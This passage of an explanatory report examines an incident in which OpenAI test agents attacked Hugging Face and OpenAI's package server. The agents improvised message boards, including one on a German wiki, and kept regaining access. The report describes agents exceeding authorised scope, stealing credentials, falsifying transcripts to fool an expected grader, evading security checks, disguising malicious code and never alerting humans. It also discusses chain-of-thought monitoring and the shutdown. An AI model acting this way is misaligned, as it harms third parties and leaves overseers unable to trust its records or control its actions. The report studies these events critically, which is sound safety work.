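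None of the milestones achieved the agents' goal. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. They stored their easier targets on the server but could not get the test to load them, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used one. Wijk and colleagues think this plan may never have been workable. The agents also learned nothing useful about the scorer from the attack on Hugging Face.

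The agents had a better chance of passing the test on their first night than later, because they could have submitted the flags they had calculated. They sent tens of thousands more messages without correcting the belief that held them back. The investigators did not establish what most agents finally submitted, and many probably stopped before they could submit anything.

Sharing information could also spread mistakes. The agents' computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, and agents on the board hoped to use these restarts to load their easier targets. After a wave of restarts on 9 July, one agent announced when the next would come and told the others to prepare, but it had very little evidence and was wrong. Another agent later forecast a wave from the gap between two earlier ones and persuaded several others, including URI23816B, to speed up their plans, but no restarts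 came at the time it had given. Agents also caused false alarms by accidentally setting off the reporting programs that agents had left for the scorer, and had to apologise on the board.

Agents duplicated each other's work throughout. The successor complained about this on its first day, and at least three agents had worked out how to falsify part of a transcript before the version that spread across the board. Agents also clashed openly. One had put a HOLD on a shared repository and was waiting for a job to run there when it found that someone had overwritten the contents. The investigators paraphrase its reasoning as calling the culprit "reckless or malign". It then started restoring the files and posting a veto. By then the board had many rules but no way to enforce them.

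Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated they were. The individual exchanges are better supported than the estimates of how far one coordinator's influence reached.

A direct test would give agents the same tasks and budgets with and without a message board, then compare how far each group got. No one has published such a comparison for these agents. Running one now would be difficult because OpenAI has locked away the internal research model.

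## What the agents concealed, and from whom

The agents on the July board did little to hide it. Each message was the name of a folder on OpenAI's package server, and agents began these names with "zz". Wijk and colleagues think they did this to put messages at the top of the folder list, because the tool that agents normally used to read it sorted names in reverse alphabetical order. Anyone at OpenAI who opened the list with the same tool would have seen the messages first.

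The agents squeezed whole requests into strings of capitals, abbreviations and handles, which made their messages hard to read. This was shorthand rather than a code, since entries had a character limit and newcomers usually understood the messages at once. On 13 July, some agents adopted signatures, which proved who had written a message but did not hide its contents.

There are small exceptions. Of the 4,489 files that Wijk and colleagues decoded from the board, 28 were in a format that encryption software produces, and the investigators do not discuss their contents. OpenAI also describes agents encrypting a private test archive before uploading it to a public Hugging Face dataset, which would have kept other visitors from reading it. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but the investigators saw none succeed.

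The July board, then, was an unauthorised channel that went largely unnoticed, but the agents did not conceal it. Many of them did want to conceal how they had obtained their answers.

### The judge the agents expected

The agents could already calculate their flags, but they wrongly expected an AI judge to read their transcripts and fail them for doing so. They had better grounds for this belief than the ExploitGym paper alone. Wijk and colleagues report that agents were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

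To satisfy the judge, an agent needed a transcript that showed an approved capture and did not show the agent seeing the calculated flag beforehand. Because of the second requirement, agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

The agents showed no similar concern about their chains of thought, though a judge with the full transcript could have read those too. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript," one agent reasoned. The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents planning to doctor their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. They suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about their reasoning being read, since OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought, but they also say the agents may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

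As a result, the agents wrote their plans to deceive the scorer where people could read them. OpenAI says the models were "highly explicit" about these attempts in their reasoning. It says the monitoring system it now runs on chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for, but the estimate is believable because the reasoning was so explicit.

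### Altered transcripts

Agents found ways to make a transcript show a command or result that differed from what had happened. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The researchers think this is an underestimate, because the AI model that counted these agents used a narrow definition. Earlier, looser counts, which included some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50%.

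Far fewer agents altered their tool records. The investigators found altered records in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. At least 30 runs had succeeded by the end of 9 July, and the techniques improved over the next two days as agents published them on the board. At least a dozen agents worked on the techniques, and nearly a hundred copied the results. The true number of transcripts is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed several cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had opened the board.

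All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests. In one, an agent told its computer to print the word REAL, and the transcript recorded the reply as SPOOFTEST. A careful reader could often have seen the agent preparing the test a little earlier in the same transcript. The investigators also looked for subtler changes and for agents that had falsified many records to achieve something, but found neither.

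The agents clearly had a more serious use in mind, though, which was to fake a legitimate capture. After one agent announced an early success, another that called itself DUPB asked whether the technique could do this. DUPB had not yet seen its calculated flag. The developer said the technique could work, but advised DUPB to wait because a failed attempt might expose DUPB to the flag and spoil its chances with the judge. Several agents were unsure whether a faked capture would work. The investigators can't say whether any agent tried to pass this way.

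OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI itself supplied. The statement could be correct if the company's monitors use a separate log, and the grader in this test did not examine transcripts. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a judge, if OpenAI had run one, would have read the same kind of transcript that they received. So would a staff member checking what an agent had done, and the false records would have misled that person too, although the agents were trying to fool a program.

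These techniques could not change earlier entries, so they did not help agents that had already seen their flags. Many of these agents tried to edit or delete the logs they could reach. Most understood that a scorer was unlikely to rely on those logs, but one went ahead anyway because "perhaps deletion helps". Another questioned whether removing the evidence was ethical and noted that someone would probably detect it. The investigators found no case up to 13 July of an agent erasing part of its real transcript. They could not rule one out, partly because a successful erasure might also remove the evidence of itself, and partly because agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems over the following week.

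### Security systems and people

Agents tried to get past automated security checks as well as the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, they reasoned very often about evading these checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. One agent noticed that Hugging Face had begun rejecting files that contained a stolen credential and looked for a way to get them accepted. Agents mostly dealt with a check when it blocked their next step, and the investigators saw no broader plan to keep the operation hidden.

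Concealment from people was much rarer. The AI-run searches turned up only a few weak examples, and the clearest of them targeted Hugging Face or others the agents were attacking, not staff at OpenAI:

- One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". Another presented a malicious file as a test of how Hugging Face's software read a format.
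- An agent that wanted access to a restricted dataset chose, from several stolen credentials, one whose account looked well established, because the request seemed more likely to gain approval.
- An agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the records it was after, "to avoid swarm and service patch". It apparently feared that other agents would use the method and that people would then notice and fix the flaw.

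Although modestly worded, the last example matters because the agent was thinking about how people would respond and about withholding information to delay them. Wijk and colleagues doubt that anyone would have fixed the flaw quickly enough to affect this agent, and they are unsure what the agent meant by a patch. The agent was also proposing to keep a secret from other agents, which was unusual because most agents on the board shared their discoveries freely.

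The misleading labels are the stronger evidence of deception. The agents most likely used them to make anyone at Hugging Face who saw the changes think they were harmless. The labels also show a weakness in the search, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the investigators' reading, reported the malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it argued that the first might have overstated the problem, because the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

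OpenAI's researchers said that a separate search for severe deception, then still under way, had found nothing notable. OpenAI's own report concludes that there was "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Both investigations relied heavily on AI models to find the relevant passages, so they are stronger evidence that such attempts were uncommon than that the attempts were always trivial.

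### Why agents joined the attack

The agents did not think the attack on Hugging Face was part of the test, which makes their concealment harder to excuse. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this belief and found frequent remarks that the activity was unintended, and no agent that had concluded otherwise. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

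The agents' stated reasons for joining anyway were mostly practical. An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to reach the scorer or learn how it worked, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 wanted credentials or other shared resources, and 44 were exploring to see what they could find. Only 21 wanted to help other agents. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they think the two main motives often overlapped.

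Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, knew that an earlier search of similar records had found nothing about its own task. It reasoned that even records of failed attempts "could have novel exploration" and that it had enough budget to help others. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

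Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent concluded that an account uploading malicious datasets probably belonged to another agent, called the activity malicious and did not join in. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to because of the "huge ethical risks", in the investigators' paraphrase, but kept using its stolen credentials.

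In a third case, an agent found that it could send email from a computer the agents had taken over. It considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but worried that this would be manipulating a real person, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan for that reason, and the first agent dropped it. The first agent's notes attribute the veto to 38148C, apparently the agent that had posted the first Hugging Face credentials and found the way into the company's servers. The agents evidently considered breaking into a company's computers a lesser offence than deceiving a person.

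### No agent alerted a human

None of the agents told a person what was happening. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that reported hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity by other agents, or thought about doing so. They found ten possible cases and judged three to six of them to be real. In each of these, the agent considered raising an alarm but did not. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported six, the top of that range.

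The investigators' AI model identified a few reasons why agents did not report the problems they found. One agent saw exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised signs of a serious security breach at Hugging Face and asked itself, "We can notify? No user." It resolved not to use the secrets it had found. A third thought it should stop using some data but believed it had no way to report the problem outside, and none of the three looked for a way to do so.

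The lack of an obvious contact is at best a partial explanation. The investigators mention no reporting channel that OpenAI had given the agents, and an agent in a test has no user waiting to read its messages. But agents on the board had searched the internet for days, asked dataset owners for access and, in the case of the vetoed email, found a working way to write to people. Agents that worked this hard to reach the scorer could probably have reached someone at Hugging Face.

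Some agents did raise concerns, but with each other. One agent saw a private key in some logs and posted on the board to call for urgent containment. It treated the other agents as the proper authority, although they were the likely source of the leak.

In nearly all of these transcripts, the agent never thought of telling anyone, which is different from deciding to hide something. The practical result for OpenAI was much the same, because none of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board warned the company about the others.

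### The dispute over "collective" and "sacrifice"

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected to the language Patel used to retell the incident (his objection is reprinted in Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). He wrote that agents could not have become "giddy with excitement" because they have no experiences, and could not die because they were never alive. For the same reasons, he argued, they could not truly sacrifice themselves.

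Seth argued that such language distracts from OpenAI's lax sandboxing and testing, could lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights on the grounds that agents might suffer. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, made a version of the first point. He argued that AI companies are in a race that rewards them for neglecting security, and that talk of what agents want hides this.

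Colleagues at Google DeepMind took opposing sides in the dispute, according to *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026). Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher there, urged safety researchers to drop terms like "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". Her colleague Henry Shevlin warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools expect them to be more passive than they are.

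Patel defended using words like "intention" and "collaboration", and said he would readily call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization. Gizmodo noted that the agents wrote of a "collective", a "swarm" and "sacrifice", but cautioned that human-like language is not evidence of conscious experience. One agent under pressure to crash its own target paused for an "emotional check" and reported that its "gut" was against doing so. A model trained on human writing could produce such language whether or not it felt anything.

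Some of the emotional language also comes from the investigators. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues quote only thirty passages of reasoning verbatim, so they paraphrased the rest and sometimes replaced the agent's words with the label "[Excitement]". "OH MY GOD!" is a direct quotation, but several other expressions of delight are not.

Most of the factual claims can be restated without the disputed words. "An agent sacrificed itself for the collective" can become "an agent ended its run early after writing that this would reduce its own chance of passing but give other runs useful information." An investigator can check the second version against the transcript and the board without assuming that the agent felt anything. The numbers of agents that joined the attack, altered records or alerted a human do not depend on the disputed words either.

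Concealment is harder to describe in neutral terms because it involves an expectation about a reader. An agent that garbles its transcript by accident has concealed nothing. There is good evidence that these agents had such an expectation. They wrote that a judge would check how they got their flags, and they acted accordingly. They falsified records of commands, warned each other about seeing flags, and left their reasoning unaltered because they thought the judge would not read it. Seth's comparison of agents following their code to water finding its way down a slope may be right about experience, but it doesn't explain why the agents altered one part of the transcript and ignored another.

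Patel therefore has the better case for using the word "intention", provided it means only that an agent acts on a goal and on expectations it has written down. That does not justify saying that agents were giddy or died, which adds emotion without explaining anything more. The word "collective" can mislead readers about what happened. It suggests that the agents had agreed on what to do and what to hide, but some of them refused to take part, vetoed one another's plans or considered keeping discoveries from the rest.

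## What happened each time access was cut

The agents at OpenAI were interrupted four times between 5 and 20 July. First, OpenAI rebuilt its package server, and then many of the agents on the July board stopped at once for unknown reasons. Hugging Face later locked out the remaining agents, and OpenAI then shut down the test and the model behind most of the activity. Agents were active again after each of the first three interruptions, but they were able to continue for a different reason each time.

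### The rebuild of 5 and 6 July

OpenAI preserved the old package server's storage and brought a new server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It assured Wijk and colleagues that the new server started empty, with none of the old messages. The shared credential and the agents' known route to administrator access were gone too.

The model, the test and its impossible tasks remained in place, and many runs could still reach the same server at once. Agents could still post messages there by creating folders, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install software. The leaders did not know that this message board mattered, so nobody tried to block messages on the server.

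Within eight days, agents had regained everything they had lost in the rebuild. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC an agent reached a public website through the new server. Agents were exchanging messages again by that afternoon. On 9 July they obtained new access credentials, valid for a year, but failed to become administrators. They gained administrator access on 13 July by using a different flaw.

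The agents that did this were almost certainly not the ones that OpenAI had cut off. Wijk and colleagues traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages from the July board to runs in their collection, the earliest of which began at about 21:00 on 7 July. Runs launched that late had never had access to the first board. The only hint that earlier agents continued is in OpenAI's list of events, which records three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new server. OpenAI does not say what made those attempts. If they came from runs launched before the rebuild, some agents had kept running after the revocation, but nothing links them to the July board.

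Inheritance is also unlikely if the new server really was empty, but two details leave some doubt. Agents had exchanged messages on a second copy of the package server in June, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it wiped that copy too. PHASEONE10841, the agent that opened the July board, also saw a repository called "zzhacked" when it first looked at the part of the server it would use. Wijk and colleagues think this may have inspired the "zz" at the start of the agent's messages. They don't say where the repository came from, and it may simply have been a public software project.

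The remaining explanation is that the July agents reinvented the board without knowing about the first one. Nextgov's report that the models brought the board back suggests that they did know about it, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues quote a July agent that mentions the first board.

### A learned habit or a new idea

Reinvention does not explain why the idea returned so soon. The internal research model had trained while the first board was in use, and OpenAI thinks the training rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Alternatively, any capable model in the same position might have thought of it.

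Agents started two boards independently on 8 July. Some were exchanging messages through one feature of the server by 17:00 UTC. PHASEONE10841 didn't know about them when it started the July board through another feature at about 23:00. OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01. That message may well be one of PHASEONE10841's test folders, because Wijk and colleagues report that the agent discovered it could create folders about seven hours before it used one to ask for help.

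Those seven hours suggest that PHASEONE10841 didn't already have a strong tendency to leave notes for others. An agent with that tendency would probably have left one as soon as it found that it could write to the server. PHASEONE10841 first spent hours testing whether folders could help it cheat, and it wrote about communication in its reasoning as if it had just discovered the possibility: "Could communicate via cache names! Interesting". But this is weak evidence, because a model doesn't remember individual training runs, so a tendency that training had strengthened could also appear in its reasoning as a new idea.

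Two separate boards show that the return did not depend on one exceptional run, but they are weak evidence of how common the idea was. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, so an idea that occurred to only one run in ten thousand would probably have occurred to several. The idea may also have been more common than the number of founders suggests, since an agent that found an existing board had little reason to start another.

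The first board is better evidence that agents could invent the idea without a precedent, because the agents that started it in May had no earlier board on that server to copy. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise boards since at least May. The investigators also note reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

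Training may still have made agents more likely to start a board. Agents wrote their notes in files in May and in folder names in July, after OpenAI had restricted the requests the server would accept. The old routine was no longer used, so if anything carried over, it was probably a general tendency to look for a shared place to write. A fair test would give the same tasks to a version of the model saved before the first board existed and count how many boards its agents started. OpenAI's report doesn't include this comparison.

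### The mass stop on 12 July

The second interruption may not have been a revocation. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the July board stopped, an event OpenAI's report does not mention. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. The runs came from two batches with different start times, so they were unlikely to have exhausted their budgets together, and the investigators saw no agents discussing a shared deadline. The investigators did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm their suspicion.

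Whatever the cause, the attack's main coordinators were gone, but the surviving agents kept using their work. One of the survivors, CDA23, became an important coordinator on 13 July. It helped organise the attack on OpenAI's package server and probably the last part of the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's reconstruction gives a rough measure of how much activity continued. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company recovered records of 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July and 3,892 on 12 July, about half as many. Nearly all of the 12 July actions came after the main coordinators had gone.

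The surviving runs carried on, and there is no sign that the runs that stopped ever returned. This complicates Patel's history, in which a second civilization ended on 12 July and a third, with a more capable model, began the next day. Nobody erased the board in between, and Wijk and colleagues attribute nearly all its messages up to the end of 13 July to runs of the same two models. The first activity that OpenAI attributes to a different model came on 19 July.

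### How Hugging Face locked the agents out

When Hugging Face cut access on 13 July, the agents had spent several days trying to reach its systems or working inside them. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's computing environment that they had taken over and used as a staging post.

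Rebuilding the machines was important because the agents had prepared for engineers to only delete their programs. The security firm SecureLayer7 describes a "self-respawning fleet" spread across eleven machines, which would have restarted after deletion. The fleet consisted of ordinary programs, while the models that directed them ran on OpenAI's computers rather than Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had stopped its runs, such programs could have kept restarting with no model directing them.

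Hugging Face also said that the attackers' system for sending commands was "self-migrating" and used public services. This is another form of software persistence that doesn't require a model to copy itself.

Wijk and colleagues paraphrase the reasoning of three agents that lost access to something they had been using:

- One found that its credential for a private software service had expired. It considered making another, found that it lacked the necessary access and decided to wait.
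- Another received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and also decided to wait.
- The third was the agent that told the board its Hugging Face credential had stopped working.

None of the three, as paraphrased, concluded that defenders had discovered the attack, and none immediately tried to break back in. These three examples may not represent how other agents reacted. OpenAI told the investigators that the last "meaningful" attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Failed attempts may have followed, but the transcripts also indicate that the agents lost their access that day.

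The lock-out seems to have worked at Hugging Face, because the company closed the way in, replaced the keys and removed what the agents had left behind. But it could not stop the agents themselves, which gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server the same day.

Only OpenAI could stop the runs, and it did not yet know that they were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

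The connection emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Willison noted that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI's report specifies that Hugging Face had replaced two of them. Copies of those two still existed a week after the lock-out, but they were useless to any agent that found them.

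### The keys that still worked

The keys that agents had stolen from OpenAI included the package server's signing key, taken on 13 July. The server used this key to recognise valid administrator credentials, so anyone who had it could make new ones. Cancelling individual credentials or deleting accounts would not have helped until OpenAI replaced the key, and OpenAI did not know it had been stolen.

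The July board was still there too, and Wijk and colleagues found that a later group of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted some of the earlier agents' practices. They did not study this group, which fell outside the dates they had agreed to investigate, but their counts give some idea of its size. The board's totals to 19 July exceed those for the week to 13 July by nearly 400 classified messages and about 700 files. The true difference may be larger, since thousands of other entries from those days remain unclassified.

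On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found the stolen signing key in a part of the package server that any agent could read without logging in. The key was encrypted, but the earlier agents had also left the means to decrypt it and code for making administrator credentials. The new agents used these to make a credential, which the server accepted. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make another credential whenever they needed one.

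This is the clearest case of inheritance in the incident. OpenAI says the model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next model at the time, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The agents and their weights were new, but they regained control because of files left by earlier runs. A human intruder who found the same files could have done much the same. OpenAI does not say whether these agents had also read the messages on the board.

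Agents also went beyond the package server that day and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a central store. These included credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A monitoring alert went off at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took control of the machine that hosted the package server and created another administrator account. According to OpenAI's list, an agent also captured a flag by solving its task as the test intended, three minutes before the shutdown began.

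### What OpenAI shut down, and when

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and ended six programs that agents had launched on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, rebuilt the affected systems and removed the package server from the agents' computing environment. The agents lost the test, the message channel and the material left by earlier runs, whereas at Hugging Face they had lost only their access to one company.

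Shutting down the models took longer. Work with the family of internal research models had reportedly stopped by 23 July. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model behind most of the July activity, along with models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version that the earlier effort had missed. OpenAI describes this version as low-traffic and does not say it did anything wrong. Still, OpenAI took about six days, during a major emergency, to notice that a model it meant to stop was still running.

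GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, remained in public use, so OpenAI also has to rely on changing its agents' working conditions. In preliminary experiments, it gave agents the software and standing instructions from Codex, its coding product, in place of the lighter instructions it uses for testing research models. Their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This suggests that reinvention depends heavily on the software and instructions around a model as well as its weights, although OpenAI measured break-ins and not whether agents rebuilt message boards.

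OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Such a rule would have been useful for the alert of 27 June. The company is also building tools to end whole groups of tests at once, which would address the delay on 19 July.

The events in OpenAI's report end on 29 July, and the report came out four weeks later. It describes no return after the final shutdown, but it covers too short a period to establish that the changes have worked.

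### Did the agents take new identities?

Reports that agents came back under new identities mix up several things that could be taken for identities. The most visible are the handles on the July board. Many handles came from the agent's task, so 23619B, 23619E and 23619F were three separate runs working on the same flaw, though someone skimming the board could easily mistake them for one agent using several names.

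Wijk and colleagues at first worried about the opposite, that several agents might be sharing one handle. Once they had a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that a handle usually belonged to one agent throughout. Neither they nor OpenAI describes an agent that lost access, chose a new handle and returned. The PHASEONE successor picked its handle to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841.

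Accounts on a server are closer to what the reports suggest, because an account can outlast the credential used to create it. Intruders often make one in case they lose their original access. Agents created two administrator accounts on the package server in June, and OpenAI removed 22 more in July. The June accounts disappeared with the old server, so they did not help anyone return. Accounts also don't reliably identify agents. In June, one agent obtained an administrator credential and another used it to create an account, which any agent with the login could then have used.

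At Hugging Face, agents tried to register their own accounts, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had not seen any succeed. The agents instead used real users' exposed credentials, so some agents would have looked like existing customers to Hugging Face's systems.

The agents of 19 July had different weights from the earlier ones, so they were new in a much stronger sense. They appeared because OpenAI had launched another model as part of its routine testing, not because earlier agents had disguised themselves to return. They found what other agents had left.

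Even within a single run, an agent's memory was not always continuous. Agents' computing environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's memory of anything since then but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that saw messages it had written and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Some agents seem to have stored backups of their notes on the board to protect against these resets. After a reset, an agent had to learn about its own past by reading, as a successor learned about its predecessor.

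### Why the agents began to sign their messages

Relying on old messages is risky when anyone can post under any name. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent because of "handle confusion" and had set off an action that nobody wanted. A different agent suspected that the impostor might be malicious. Nextgov's account of agents worrying about an impostor fits this second agent, but the impersonation that Wijk and colleagues document was an accident.

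CDA23 responded at 07:33 with a rule that future GO messages, the board's signal to proceed, would need a digital signature. To sign messages, an agent creates two linked keys, keeps the private key and posts the public key next to its handle. It signs each message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and the message is unaltered.

CDA23 introduced signatures while agents were waiting for a signal to attack OpenAI's package server. A false GO could have made them attack too early. Wijk and colleagues believe the signatures were mainly meant to let agents prove who they were when giving orders to proceed or stop. The attack went ahead a little over an hour later, but the investigators do not say whether a signed message triggered it.

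Eighteen other agents posted public keys in the next two and a half hours. The 19 agents sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, about 0.6% of the traffic since the July board opened. CDA23 sent 90 of them, and the five most frequent signers sent about 60%. Three agents signed only once. Signing started late, and only a small group of agents did it.

Agents also varied in how carefully they used signatures. One checked the signatures on the first few messages before it authorised the next step. Another created a key that it planned to use only for important decisions. A third considered verifying a message that appeared to come from an agent called FRESHX, but ran the script without checking, so a forged signature would have worked. It then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation.

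A valid signature showed only that the writer held the same private key as whoever had first claimed the handle, and nothing established who that was. If one run had given its key file to another, the second could have signed as the first, and the board would have appeared to show a single agent surviving from one run to the next.

The later agents that rediscovered the board sent many more signed messages. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether these agents made their own keys or used any that the earlier agents had left.

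## Messages left on a German wiki and other public sites

While some agents exchanged messages on OpenAI's package server in May and June, others did so on the public internet. In a report published by collusion.wiki on 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described about 18,000 posts by agents that called themselves OpenAI's. The agents used more than 3,700 names, according to *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the IT company noze's article about the report. The agents left most of the posts on DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki with only 20 other edits in the past decade.

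The wiki kept almost all of the posts, including those on deleted pages, so anyone can read what the agents wrote. The two boards on OpenAI's package server are not open to the public in this way. But researchers outside OpenAI do not have the agents' reasoning behind the wiki posts.

### How shared answers helped

The agents had to look up public statistics, such as workforce figures for US states, under time limits. A task usually had five questions, which arrived one at a time. In an example that collusion.wiki reconstructed, the agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question. It then had a break of about 43 minutes, during which it could search the web and run experiments but didn't know the next question. From the second question on, it had very little time to answer, in one case 65 seconds.

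An agent that learned the next question during the break could find the answer before the clock started. One post listed four states that had come up so far (Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan and West Virginia) and asked any agent further along to add the next. This could work only if several runs faced the same questions at different times, which the agents evidently believed.

Agents also studied how the test ended. One warned the others that a run would probably stop as soon as an agent gave its last answer, so they should post the question before answering it. Another set up an outside counter that recorded about every 1.5 seconds that the agent's computing environment was still running, so agents could work out when it had closed. Some tried to predict which questions they would get.

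In the posts that noze and collusion.wiki describe, agents shared a lot but divided little of the work. Each agent had its own questions to answer whether or not it helped the others, and neither account describes assignments like those on the July board.

noze states that the task contained no instruction to cooperate. That is plausible, but the researchers worked out the task from the posts and had not seen OpenAI's instructions. They do have evidence that OpenAI had not intended the exchange, because it allowed the agents to read the web and blocked them from writing to it. The agents got around the block because of a quirk in the wiki's old software.

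It is less clear how so many short-lived runs found the same obscure site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggested that training might have built knowledge of the wiki into the model, so later runs had it from the start. noze prefers an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people who need to meet but cannot talk will pick the place they expect others to pick. Runs of one model should be especially good at this because they tend to make the same guess.

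The researchers' own search gives noze's explanation some support. They asked Kimi K3, another developer's model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to under such a restriction, and its answers led them to the family of software that DSEWiki uses. A model could therefore suggest old wikis without any special training. That doesn't explain why the agents settled on DSEWiki, though some may have found earlier posts while searching the web for their task.

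### From the first attempts to the sudden stop

The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, a day before an agent posted the first request for help on OpenAI's package server. They first succeeded on DSEWiki on 24 May, and initially posted lists of links useful for their tasks. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam, according to Willison, but agents kept posting.

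Activity jumped on 16 June. Agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week and began to address each other directly. On 20 June one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it worked.

By then the moderator was deleting pages again. On 19 June an agent noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach it last, and left a notice telling readers where to look "if this page vanishes".

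The agent announced the backup page in plain English on the public German wiki. It was trying to keep the information available and did nothing to hide it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) nevertheless gives the page as its example of the agents trying to conceal themselves from the people limiting their communications.

The backup page also provides little evidence about whether agents can keep operating after their access is revoked. The moderator removed messages, but anyone could still edit the wiki, so the agents never lost the ability to post. At best, the backup delayed the loss of one page. It does show an agent predicting what a person would do next and preparing for it. According to noze, each run ended within an hour, so most of the agents that could have used the backup would have started after the run that created it had ended.

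The "ZZZ" resembles the "zz" that began agents' messages on the July board, but the July agents probably wanted their messages to appear first in a list. Both groups were responding to alphabetical order, which is a weak reason to suspect a connection.

The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, after agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first visited the wiki the day before, and collusion.wiki concludes that the company probably intervened. The timing fits, although most of the visits came after the agents stopped, with 33 such addresses appearing on 26 June alone. Alternatively, OpenAI may have finished that batch of tasks. Because the runs were so short, the company could have ended the activity by not launching any more.

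A few more edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July. They most likely came from new runs, since a run from 22 June would have had to last more than a week. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had blocked the wiki in the meantime or whether the new runs had read the old posts. The July edits could be a small case of reinvention or inheritance, or come from an unrelated task that OpenAI had never restricted.

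### Why there were thousands of names

A large number of runs is a simpler explanation for the 3,700 names than repeated attempts to avoid detection. Each run began without any memory of earlier ones and needed a name to sign with, so new runs would have produced new names even if nobody had ever deleted a post. On average, a name appears on about five posts.

Roughly half of the agents' names referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan's account of the report. One agent called itself OpenAIResearchMar23Smoking, which combines the company's name, what looks like a date and the subject of its task. Names like this helped agents with the same questions find each other and helped the researchers trace the activity to OpenAI.

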